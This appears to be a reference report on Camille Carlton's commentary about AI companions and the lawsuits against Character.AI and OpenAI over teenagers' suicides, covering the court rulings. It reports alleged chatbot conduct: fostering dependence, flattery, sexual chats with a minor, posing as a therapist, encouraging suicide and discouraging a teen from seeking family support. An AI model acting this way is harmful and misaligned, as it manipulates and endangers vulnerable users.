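# Camille Carlton's podcast and press interviews on AI companions and the Character.AI case

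## Who Camille Carlton is, and the case that brought the interviews

Camille Carlton is a technology policy specialist at the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US nonprofit that tries to change the incentives behind social media and artificial intelligence. From late 2024 Carlton spoke often in public about AI companions, chatbots built to simulate friendship, romance or another personal relationship with the user. These comments were prompted by a lawsuit that Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, filed in October 2024 against the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. CHT advised Garcia's lawyers. Much of what Carlton said over the next two years, on CHT's own podcast and in the press, relates to that case or to the ones that followed it.

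Carlton's background is in policy research. According to the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) staff biography *Camille Carlton*, Carlton has a master's degree in development from the London School of Economics, with a focus on technology and society. SXSW's speaker page, also titled *Camille Carlton*, lists earlier jobs in financial and health technology and a period at the University of California, Berkeley, studying the power of online platforms. Carlton was CHT's Policy Director when Garcia sued and through 2025, and was Senior Director of Strategy and Impact by 2026. Carlton had commented on AI regulation before the lawsuit. CHT's *In the Press* lists a New York Times article with Carlton from 23 August 2023, headlined "The U.S. Regulates Cars, Radio and TV. When Will It Regulate A.I.?", and CHT also lists a piece from that May in the Canadian paper The Hill Times.

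Carlton gave the longest interviews on *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast that the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) releases every other Thursday. Its co-hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founded CHT, so Carlton was answering questions from colleagues, which affected the conversation. In the first of these episodes, Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), Harris laid out a good part of the argument before Carlton did, including the "race to intimacy", CHT's phrase for companies competing to form emotional bonds with users as social media companies once competed for attention. Harris did raise the obvious doubt, whether Sewell was already vulnerable, but the other guest, the lawyer Meetali Jain, answered it. Jain directs the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two organisations representing Garcia.

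### The Garcia complaint

Garcia's complaint, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), describes the product in detail, though only from one side. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, formed Character.AI in November 2021 and opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. Users talked with "characters", which could imitate a celebrity, a fictional figure or someone the user had invented. Anyone who made a character gave it a name, a picture, a greeting and some description or sample dialogue. The company's large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, generated everything else the character wrote.

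The app was free, and a subscription at $9.99 a month bought faster replies and some extras. Garcia's lawyers said the app had about 139,000 subscribers and cost $30 million a month to run. On those figures, the company would have needed around $215 a month from each subscriber to break even. The lawyers concluded that the value lay in the conversations users supplied as training data and in what the founders might be worth to a bigger firm. In August 2024 Google hired both founders and licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal. Garcia alleged that Character.AI rated the app as suitable for children of 12 and over until about July 2024. The rating then rose to 17.

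Sewell began using the app in April 2023, two weeks after turning 14, and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. He lost sleep, and later in the year he paid for his subscription with a card meant for school snacks. His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. Neither the therapist nor his parents knew about the chatbots. He died on 28 February 2024.

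The most serious allegations concern what the chatbots wrote. Garcia's lawyers reproduced sexual exchanges between the characters and Sewell, who had mentioned his age in his chats. They alleged that the company programmed its characters to pass as real people, including a licensed psychotherapist. They also alleged that when Sewell wrote about suicide, one character kept returning to the subject and once encouraged him when he expressed doubts. Jain said on the podcast that the same character had at other times tried to dissuade him, and that no message directing him to help appeared in the conversations the lawyers could read. Garcia argues that all this resulted from how the company designed the product.

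Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company's legal name, along with Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. She had less evidence for her claims about Google than for those about the chats. She had transcripts of many of her son's conversations, but her lawyers pleaded "upon information and belief" that Google contributed money, staff and technology to the product. Lawyers use that phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. Jain offered two theories. Either Google quietly endorsed the founders' departure to build what it would not release under its own name, or it at least knew the risks and supplied computing power anyway.

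Garcia is an attorney, and Jain said Garcia saw the suit as part of a larger effort. Garcia wanted to warn other parents and wanted companies to install safeguards before releasing such products. Jain also spoke of keeping AI chatbots away from under-18s altogether, and of "disgorgement", a remedy that can force a company to give up improperly obtained data or destroy a model trained on it.

### Product liability and Section 230

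Garcia's lawyers brought many claims, including negligence and deceptive trade practices, but Carlton talked most about product liability. This law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. In its strict form, the injured person has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that the maker was careless. Garcia alleged two defects, a design that was not reasonably safe for minors and a failure to warn children and parents of dangers the company could foresee.

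Product liability law grew up around physical goods, so the lawyers spent several pages arguing that the app counts as a product. They wrote that it comes in uniform copies and that the company sells it to a mass market. They also quoted Shazeer describing Character.AI as "a product first company". Privacy World's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rise of Product Liability Tort Litigation* (2024), a legal commentary from the month after the filing, identified the next thing to watch as whether the suit would survive a motion to dismiss. That is a defendant's request to end a case early because the complaint, even if its facts are taken as true, states no valid claim. The defendants filed such motions in January 2025. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* reports that in May the court let the case go on, treating the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect lay in its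 design. Because a judge deciding such a motion assumes the plaintiff's facts are true, the ruling left every allegation above unproved.

In the November 2024 episode, Carlton pointed out that product liability law varies by US state, so the same facts might have led to a different result if Sewell had lived elsewhere. Carlton wanted clearer liability rules across the country. Harris then mentioned that CHT had already drafted a federal liability framework.

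The other law that comes up constantly is Section 230, a 1996 US statute that largely shields online services from liability for content that others supply. Social media companies have relied on it for years. Garcia's lawyers tried to keep it out of the case from the start by pleading that Character.AI was itself the "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates the material. By their account, a character's maker supplies only the opening greeting in a chat. Carlton made the same argument more simply on the podcast, saying that the company built the model and the model generated the output, so a shield for other people's content is "less relevant here". Carlton worded this carefully, but Jain went further and described the statute as full immunity for companies. CHT later corrected this in the episode notes, because Congress has made exceptions, such as for sex trafficking.

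### The Texas families

On 9 December 2024 two families in Texas sued the same defendants in federal court. The same two legal organisations represented them, and CHT again consulted. National Law Review's *New Lawsuits Targeting Personalized AI Chatbots Highlight Need for AI Quality Assurance* gives the children's ages as 17 and 11. The older child is autistic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Autistic Teen’s Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024). His family alleged that chatbots encouraged him to harm himself and, after he complained about screen time limits, suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the younger child was nine when she first used the app. Her family alleged that it exposed her to "hypersexualized content". The families asked the court to shut the platform down until the company had dealt with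 the dangers.

The second suit mattered to the plaintiffs' side because it made the first look less like an isolated event. Jain made this point in the announcement, Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI’s Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024). The suit does show that other families had similar complaints, but not how common such experiences were among the app's millions of users. It is also not really an independent check on the first, since the same lawyers and consultants prepared both cases.

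### What Carlton did in the litigation

In a social media post of 18 December 2024, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) called Carlton "an expert advisor on two high-profile lawsuits against Character.AI". Carlton was neither a party to the suits nor one of the lawyers. CHT itself held the formal role, which its *Litigation Case Study* describes as expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers. (The same page dates Garcia's suit to November 2024, but the court's stamp is dated 22 October.) CHT's staff researched how Character.AI's product was designed, trained the legal team on how the technology worked, and helped "shape arguments" about why the company had built it that way. CHT also counts more than 150 pieces of media coverage as part of its communications work on the case.

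This gave Carlton knowledge that most commentators lacked. On the podcast, Carlton described the small, repeated expressions of attachment in the chatbots' messages and cited "all of our testing" to support the claim that characters did not follow their makers' instructions. Jain gave the example of a character that testers told not to engage in anything sexual, but which did so within minutes. These observations are useful, but they come from tests run for one side of a lawsuit, and listeners could not repeat those tests.

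Nobody on the plaintiffs' side knew what data had gone into Character.AI's model, as Jain admitted in the same episode. Carlton inferred that child sexual abuse material was "likely in Character AI's model" because researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had found images of it in public datasets used to train AI. Carlton said this was an assumption, but it is a poor one because the researchers had found images, and Character.AI's characters ran on a model trained to produce text.

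CHT also had a stake in the case. It wanted the plaintiffs to win, and it was campaigning for liability laws that a win would help advance. In its *Policy in Action*, it spoke openly of "supporting" the litigation. Jain told Harris that advocates had been "waiting for a concrete use case of AI harms" when Garcia's email arrived. In the Texas announcement, Carlton stated the plaintiffs' allegation as fact, saying that Character.AI had acted "with total disregard for user safety".

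The same is largely true of the suit that Matthew and Maria Raine brought against OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had been using ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot not built specifically for companionship. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI says that CHT "helped launch" the case and handled both messaging and technical advice. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. CHT added a disclaimer to Carlton's podcast episode about the case, Center for Humane Technology's *How OpenAI's ChatGPT Guided a Teen to His Death* (2025), saying that nothing in it was on behalf of the family or the legal team. That does not make Carlton a neutral observer,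 and the Tech Justice Law Project quoted Carlton in its press release for the Raines' suit as well.

This is a reason to read Carlton's interviews roughly as one would read a well-briefed advocate, but not to disbelieve them. Claims that the chat logs or outside research can confirm deserve more weight than claims about what the companies intended.

### The appearances

The table gives Carlton's main appearances. The press pieces come from CHT's own lists, one for 2023, one for December 2024 and one running to May 2025. Of the nine listed pieces that appeared after Garcia sued, seven came out either within four days in December 2024, when the Texas families filed, or within three days in April 2025, when the court was considering the motions to dismiss.

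| Date | Where | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2023 | The New York Times | When the US will regulate AI |
| 7 November 2024 | *Your Undivided Attention*, with Jain; Harris hosting | The Garcia suit |
| 9 December 2024 | Ars Technica | The Texas suit |
| 11 December 2024 | Ars Technica | Character.AI's new safety measures for teenagers |
| 12 December 2024 | The Washington Post; New York Post | The Texas attorney general's investigation of Character.AI and other firms |
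| 18 December 2024 | CHT video | What AI companions are |
| 23 February 2025 | FPS BOSA, a Belgian government service | The effect of companion chatbots on society |
| 27 to 29 April 2025 | Politico Pro; MLex; Ars Technica | Character.AI's free-speech defence |
| 1 May 2025 | Axios | Meta's plans for chatbot friends |
| 21 May 2025 | Statements issued jointly with Jain | The ruling on the motions to dismiss |
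| 26 August 2025 | *Your Undivided Attention*; Raskin hosting | The Raine suit |
| 2 April 2026 | *Your Undivided Attention*, with Pete Furlong of CHT's policy team; Harris taking part | *The AI Roadmap*, CHT's policy report |

This report leaves out the podcast's July 2025 episode on chatbots and free speech because its guests were Jain and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, not Carlton. Carlton also talked to Sanjay Puri on the podcast *RegulatingAI*, in an interview that Soumoshree Mukherjee wrote up for The American Bazaar, and gave a TED Talk in 2026. Her public conversation with the founder of All Tech Is Human, announced as *AI and What Makes Us Human, a Fireside Chat with Camille Carlton*, moved away from the lawsuits to how recommendation systems affect people's tastes.

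## Did the product's design cause the harm?

Carlton's main claim is that Sewell Setzer's death followed from decisions about how to build the app. In the November 2024 episode, Harris asked how design features, as opposed to "just conversations", could cause harm. Carlton answered that Character.AI had intentionally used "high-risk anthropomorphic design" to keep Sewell online for longer. Anthropomorphic design means product choices that make a machine seem human, such as first-person speech, claimed feelings or an invented daily life.

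### How a chatbot builds attachment

The argument starts with what a company gains from a conversation. Carlton wrote in *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?*, an explainer for CHT, that AI platforms have moved away from advertising and instead collect user data to train their models. Longer conversations yield more data, which makes the model "more formidable". Jain added on the podcast that young users' private thoughts are especially valuable because companies can hardly get them anywhere else. Harris stressed investors, arguing that a start-up valued at a billion dollars has to grow fast, so it will flatter its users and sexualise their chats if that keeps them there. The old race for engagement then becomes a "race to intimacy". A month later, Carlton combined the two motives, saying in the Tech Justice Law Project's announcement of the Texas suit that developers "recklessly race to grow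 user bases and harvest data".

A company that wants long, intimate conversations will train its model to produce them. Carlton called this the "back end" of the design. The model is trained for personalisation and emotion, so that a character claims to be human or says it can feel the user. One of Carlton's examples was a bot that apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been having dinner. Fillers such as "um" and "I feel like" also make the character sound human. The "front end" is the app's look and, in a later version, voice calls in which a character modelled on a celebrity could speak in that celebrity's voice.

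Small appeals shocked Carlton most, more than the more dramatic sexual or suicidal exchanges in the complaint. In one, a character said "Please don't ever leave me"; in another, a character hoped the user would never fall in love with someone in the user's own world. Carlton thought these appeals worked over months, so that a user could look back and not know how the attachment had formed. Carlton also thought they worked better on young people, whose prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in self-control, is still developing.

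The chat logs support part of this. Jain described messages in which the character asked Sewell to promise to stay away from women in his own world. The word "intentionally" is harder to support. A model that learns from human conversation may well mention dinner without anyone intending it, because people mention dinner. Carlton's other remark about the dinner line, that it was "fully unnecessary", is a better argument. The company could have tried to train the habit out of the model, and a charge that it neglected to do so needs much less proof of what anyone there was thinking.

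The data motive also does not fully explain why the company would want long conversations. Every extra hour of chat uses computing power, which costs money, and by the complaint's figures the app was already losing a lot of it. Long conversations made business sense only if an investor or a buyer would pay for the users, the data or the technology. Google's $2.7 billion deal suggests that one would, but Google got the founders and a licence for the model, so we cannot tell from the price what the chats were worth.

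Character.AI rejected the description of its product. In Axios' *Chatbot companions pose dangers to teens* (2024), the company's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, said that average use was "certainly not hours and hours a day", and a spokesperson said that the characters were for entertainment and not companionship. An average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who are the ones in the lawsuits. The entertainment argument is stronger, because someone who opens a chat with a queen from a fantasy series wants her to talk as though she has a life, and a character that kept denying it would spoil the game. That argument is much harder to make for a character that claims to be a licensed therapist.

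### Who makes a character

Character.AI could also distance itself somewhat from the characters because users make so many of them. A spokesperson told Axios that users created hundreds of thousands of new ones every day. Carlton referred to these users as "so-called" developers because they only write a short prompt over the company's model. Carlton thought Character.AI was trying to "skirt responsibility" in advance by describing them as creators. The plaintiffs' tests, in which characters ignored their makers' instructions, support this view.

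The company explained bad replies differently, saying that users often prompt a chatbot "to try to elicit that kind of response", according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*. Some users surely do. Jain did not say on the podcast how many tests the plaintiffs had run or what the testers typed after the first instruction, so we cannot tell from the tests how often the model gives bad replies without such prompting.

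Users sometimes contribute the harmful part. Fortune (2025) reported that the BBC had found bots on the platform imitating two dead British teenagers, Brianna Ghey, whom two other teenagers murdered, and Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14. The offence there came from a user's choice of person, whereas the model wrote the replies that caused harm over about ten months in Sewell's case. Character.AI's remedy also fits Carlton's account. In December 2024 the company moved teenagers to a separate model, which a spokesperson called "more conservative". Changing the model would have been strange if users' instructions decided how the characters behaved.

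Carlton's attempt to explain the sexual replies by the model's training data was weaker. The inference about child abuse images relies on a Stanford study of LAION-5B, a collection of links to captioned images that developers use to train image generators. Character.AI's text model could have picked up sexual language from ordinary erotic fiction on the web or from its users' chats, so the replies are not evidence of illegal images either. Carlton's explainer makes the vaguer claim that the training data "likely includes violent and illegal internet data", which is harder to fault but explains less.

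### What the founders knew

Jain told Harris that the legal duty of care depends on which harms a reasonable person could have foreseen. As evidence on this point, Carlton said that both founders had co-written a paper on the harms of anthropomorphic design while at Google. Carlton did not name the paper but connected it with the technology that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had come to believe was sentient. That technology was LaMDA, a chatbot model that Shazeer, De Freitas and dozens of co-authors introduced in a 2022 paper.

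Most of the LaMDA paper describes how Google trained the model and measured the quality and safety of its answers. A short passage late in the paper warns that people may talk to such a system without knowing that it is artificial, or may attribute a personality to it, and that others could exploit this to deceive them. So Carlton was right that the founders had put their names to a warning before they opened Character.AI to the public. But Carlton made one passage sound like the subject of the paper, and Harris, repeating the claim, spoke of a paper "about the foreseeable harms of anthropomorphic design". The passage shows that the founders knew people might take such a system for a person, which is the first step in Carlton's argument, but it does not predict that a teenager will become dependent on a fictional character.

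### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

The second death was a harder test of the argument because the product, ChatGPT, was not a companion app. Adam Raine started using it regularly in September 2024. According to PolitiFact, he asked about geometry, chemistry and university admissions, and soon began to confide in it. In March 2025 he wrote that it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. ChatGPT replied that Adam's brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, whereas it had "seen it all". By then Adam was spending four hours a day on ChatGPT, and he died in April.

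Adam's parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT formed a bond with him and drew him away from "his real-life support system" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that it discouraged him from talking to his mother, gave him information about methods of suicide and offered to help with a suicide note.

Carlton discussed the case with Raskin in the August 2025 episode and put the argument in writing two weeks later, in *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions* (Carlton, 2025). Carlton blamed OpenAI for a chatbot that asked follow-up questions when a closed answer would have been enough, spoke to Adam in the first person as a friend, validated what he told it, and stored his most private disclosures to prolong later conversations. In Carlton's account, OpenAI's motive differed slightly from Character.AI's. OpenAI wanted emotional attachment because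 attachment brings engagement, and engagement brings a dominant share of the market. Center for Humane Technology's *Key Takeaways*, which Carlton wrote with two colleagues, adds the demand for training data as a motive. It also alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cut the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model behind Adam's chats, to a week in order to launch before Google's new model.

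Carlton's argument about Character.AI only partly applies to ChatGPT. She granted that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a productivity tool, while Character.AI marketed characters meant to "feel alive". ChatGPT's features are also more ordinary. A good tutor asks follow-up questions, and memory saves a student from explaining the same course twice. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2025), an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not designed the memory feature to extend conversations, and for homework that is easy to believe. None of these features is a defect in itself. Carlton's case depends on whether ChatGPT should have behaved differently once the conversations turned to suicide.

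On that question the evidence is better than anything Carlton had about Character.AI. *Key Takeaways* says that OpenAI's system flagged Adam's chats for self-harm ten times as often by the end of a four-month period as at the beginning, and that ChatGPT continued regardless. If the figure is right, the company's software detected the problem but the company had no adequate response in place. Carlton compared this with copyright, where ChatGPT breaks off when a user asks for protected material. The comparison shows that OpenAI can make ChatGPT stop, but not that stopping is the right response, since cutting off a suicidal teenager could do harm. Carlton's proposals to limit use, keep human-like features off by default, and hand users over to human help are easier to defend.

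Another of CHT's figures is much less informative. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam mentioned it 213 times, according to *Key Takeaways*. But chatbots write far more than their users do, as the 384-word reply shows. OpenAI also says many of ChatGPT's messages recommended a crisis line, and such messages may well mention suicide too.

In its first public response, on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines, but that some safeguards might fail in longer conversations. A statement published by 404 Media and reposted as *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* said they can become "less reliable in long interactions". This admission supports Carlton's argument, because if the protection weakens as a chat goes on, any feature that lengthens chats is a safety problem, whatever OpenAI's reason for adding it.

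OpenAI also planned to strengthen protections for children and make it easier for users to contact people they trust, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), but said it would not refer self-harm conversations to the police, for privacy reasons. Fortune (2025) reported in September that OpenAI would also route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In December, OpenAI published *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which has separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

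It is less clear whether OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be so agreeable. The Raines blame GPT-4o's human-like manner and its sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. In their complaint, quoted by Fortune (2025), they call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". OpenAI's written rules prohibited sycophancy, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, but the company admitted that it had not tested for it before an update in April 2025. That looks more like negligence than a plan. But Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a series of updates earlier that year that increased people's use of ChatGPT and made it act like a friend and confidant.

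The April update probably had nothing to do with Adam's death, since its dates suggest that it came out afterward. OpenAI withdrew it about a week after release and less than three weeks after he died, according to an article on the site of Edelson, the Raines' law firm. *Key Takeaways* mentions the withdrawal right after listing the features Adam encountered, so a reader could easily connect the two. The same page calls general-purpose chatbots "equally capable" of causing psychological harm. One death can show that such a chatbot is capable of causing harm, but showing that it is equally capable would require comparing how often each kind of product harms its users.

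### Vulnerability, warnings and safeguards

Many people first object that these teenagers were already in trouble. Jain said of Sewell that "there may have been other factors at play in his real life" but that the character had drawn him, over months, into a fantasy in which he had to rescue it. She pointed out that his chats had begun as harmless banter and factual questions. His medical history doesn't settle the question, because the therapist diagnosed him about seven months after he started using the app. The diagnosis may reflect an earlier problem, an effect of the chats, or both.

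Vulnerability also matters less than it first seems to, because a company with millions of users has to expect that some of them will be unhappy. In August 2024, the month before Adam began asking for help with homework, OpenAI warned in a report on GPT-4o that users might form social relationships with the model, "possibly affecting healthy relationships". Still, we cannot tell from one person's chats what would have happened to that person without them.

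Character.AI told CBS News that every chat already carried a disclaimer. Jain replied that the characters contradicted it. The disclaimer stated that everything was made up, but a "therapist" would insist within minutes that it was real and had a PhD, and Jain said that the testers themselves sometimes wondered whether a person had taken over. Carlton added that reviewers in the app stores and people on Reddit believed the same. People who post about such things are not a representative sample of users, but their posts show that the disclaimer did not convince some of them. It may also have been the wrong warning for Sewell. Garcia told CBS that her son thought he could leave his reality and enter the character's. A boy who believes that already knows the character does not live in his world, so a reminder that it is not real may not weaken his attachment.

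Character.AI announced its new safeguards on 12 December 2024, three days after the Texas families sued. Besides the separate model for teenagers, it promised:

- a pop-up with a suicide prevention line when the site detects language about suicide or self-harm;
- a notice after an hour on the platform, which under-18s would have less power to change;
- more prominent disclaimers;
- parental controls, its first, in early 2025.

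Users still reported their own age. In a statement the Center for Humane Technology (2024) released the same day, Carlton welcomed the Texas attorney general's investigation and accused the company of putting children's lives at risk to collect their data, but did not mention the safeguards. Carlton had already said on the podcast that the company's earlier move to a higher age rating was "likely" an attempt to stop bad press. That may be so, but a company's motive does not determine whether a safety measure works.

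The children's media group Common Sense Media reported in *AI Companions Decoded* that its testers easily got around Character.AI's protections for teenagers. The company could not use those safeguards to answer the claims about Sewell anyway, because he died ten months before they were introduced. If anything, they make it harder for the company to argue that it could not have had a suicide pop-up in 2023.

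Carlton conceded in the explainer that companions "can provide an entertaining experience for some users". Jain allowed that there might be beneficial uses, "but certainly not for children", and said there was very little to suggest that children had benefited. Common Sense Media's risk assessment of Character.AI likewise recommends that nobody under 18 use social AI companions. These views are compatible with a benefit to some adults. Such a benefit counts against the idea that human-like design is harmful in itself, and supports treating it as a risk that depends on who uses the product and for how long.

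### The evidence on psychological effects

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* cites a Common Sense Media finding that 72% of American teenagers have tried AI companions and 52% use them regularly, and it notes that tragedies like Adam's are not the norm. With that many users, some will be in crisis whether or not the chatbots make anything worse, so deaths alone are a poor guide to the risk. Carlton's argument therefore needs evidence that a company's choices change how a chatbot behaves, and that this behaviour changes how people feel.

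There is good evidence for the first part. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is an audit of 56 conversations, each 20 turns long, with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every conversation. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and did less to escalate conversations or reinforce delusions. The researchers concluded that company policy influences these behaviours. They also found large differences between the chat interface and the API, which programmers use to access a model and most researchers use to test it, so automated tests may miss behaviour that ordinary users encounter. The audit did not measure how the chatbots' replies affected the people who read them.

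The most relevant experiment on how chatbots affect people is a four-week trial of 981 participants by Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others, as Carlton would predict. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. The randomized comparison gave a less clear result. Voice seemed at first to do better than text on loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. The participants were also adults who talked to ChatGPT for a month, whereas the Character.AI case involves a 14-year-old who spent most of a year talking to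 a character that said it loved them.

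## Is a chatbot's output a product or speech?

Garcia could use product liability law only if the app counted as a product. Carlton began with this point in the Center for Humane Technology's November 2024 podcast episode, telling Harris that the case "asserts that artificial intelligence is a product" and that a company that designs a product without safety features should be held responsible for the harm.

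Character.AI argued that its app was a service, which would put it outside product liability, and that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred Garcia's claims in any case. These are separate questions, since a product can also carry speech. If a cookbook's metal binding cuts the cook, the book is a defective product, but courts have generally refused to treat bad information in a book that way. In *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode from April 2026, Carlton's colleague Pete Furlong said that the companies' speech argument rests on the idea that AI is "not a product". This conflates the two questions, because a company could concede that its app is a product and still win on speech.

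### Section 230 and the differences between states

The companies' behaviour supports Carlton's view that Section 230 matters less when a company's own model writes the text. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), no defendant had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases by October 2025, a year after Garcia sued. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect AI companies to try this defence eventually but think it "highly unlikely" to succeed. Their reason, slightly different from Carlton's, is that plaintiffs increasingly attack specific design features, an approach that has already worked against social media companies.

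Carlton's warning that another state's law might have produced another outcome also looks sound. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway had to work out what Florida law means by a "product". The legal guide Florida follows gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples but never defines the word, so Conway looked at how other judges had treated software. A Florida trial court had counted Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a suit over a crash. The answer can differ even between courts in the same state. In California, a state court had called Facebook more like a service, while a federal court had let product claims go ahead against particular features of social media platforms.

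### The right to hear a chatbot

Character.AI filed its motion to dismiss on 24 January 2025. Its first heading, reproduced in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), begins "The First Amendment prohibits tort liability against media and technology companies". A tort is a civil wrong such as negligence, so the company was asking for protection from nearly everything in the complaint.

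Character.AI relied on listeners' rights, the First Amendment interest of an audience in receiving speech. Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, quotes the company's claim that the Constitution protects "the rights of listeners to receive speech regardless of its source". The company also cited Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the amendment mentions speech and not speakers. On this argument, a chatbot's lack of rights does not matter because the app's millions of users have a right to receive its output.

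Garcia's lawyers replied that speech requires someone who means to say something, and that a language model has no intentions. They cited a 1980s case about Blackie, a cat in Augusta, Georgia, whose owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech and asked the public for contributions. The owners objected to paying for a business licence, and a federal appeals court refused to consider Blackie's free-speech rights because he was not a "person". Character.AI answered that the court's remark about Blackie was a joke in a footnote and did not discuss listeners. That is a good answer because nobody in the case had claimed a right to hear Blackie.

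The lawyers argued the motions before Conway on 28 April 2025. Politico Pro, MLex and Ars Technica published comments from Carlton on the free-speech defence within a day of the hearing.

### What Conway decided

Conway ruled on 21 May, and began by agreeing with the company that it could defend its users' rights as listeners. A business can sometimes defend its customers' rights, as a beer seller did in a 1976 Supreme Court case about a law that stopped young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer. In a footnote, Conway cited Blackie's case and added that the chatbot itself is not a "person" and has no protection under the Bill of Rights.

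The company still had to show that its users were receiving speech, and Conway was not persuaded. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, which both have First Amendment protection, but Conway wrote that they had not explained how it resembled them and "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett had asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like that example, and concluded that the court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at this stage.

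Jain had pointed to this opening on the podcast six months earlier. She said the justices in that summer's social media case had left room for a different result when AI generates the content, and that lawyers should "seize the openings".

For product liability, Conway treated the app as a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The complaints about design included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to screen out indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. The complaints about content concerned the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. Conway let the product claims go ahead because, on Garcia's account, the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

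Most of the other claims survived too. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough for Google to be liable as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting, and that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The two founders could still argue later that a Florida court lacked jurisdiction over them.

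Conway did not decide whether chatbot output is speech, or whether the First Amendment would defeat Garcia's claims if it is. Conway also did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and the ruling does not mention Section 230. The parties settled in January 2026, before a trial could resolve these questions.

### How people read the ruling

Many headlines reported Conway's hesitation as a decision. Examples include TechSpot's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected* by the First Amendment and the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Akin's headline is literally true of the footnote about the chatbot, but it omits that the company won the right to argue for its users. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* presents one limited ruling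 and one refusal to rule as two rulings. The Associated Press report, republished by the Free Speech Center, was more accurate because it kept the words "at this stage" and mentioned the users' rights.

Carlton's statement that day avoided these mistakes, mostly because it hardly discussed the law. In Center for Humane Technology's *Statement from the Tech Justice Law Project*, Carlton called the ruling "a tidal shift for AI developers racing their models to market" and the most significant challenge yet to Silicon Valley's habit of profiting from "defective and harmful AI products". This is reasonable as a prediction about how nervous the companies would become, but too strong as a description of the law, because one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss does not bind other courts.

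The unsigned text under Carlton's quotation is more specific, saying that AI systems "can, in fact, be considered products under the law". CHT's statement is fair, but it omits Conway's limit to design defects. The legal team was less precise. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) describes the core issue as whether the language model behind the chatbots is a defective product. Conway had applied the word "product" to the app, and only for some of the claims.

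Free-speech groups objected to the ruling on speech. The most detailed criticism was *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. AEI found it odd to ask, as Barrett had, whether a platform's owners had made an editorial choice, because Conway had already accepted that this case concerned the users' right to receive speech. AEI preferred the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, which protected video games because they communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters and dialogue, both of which are common in Character.AI's product.

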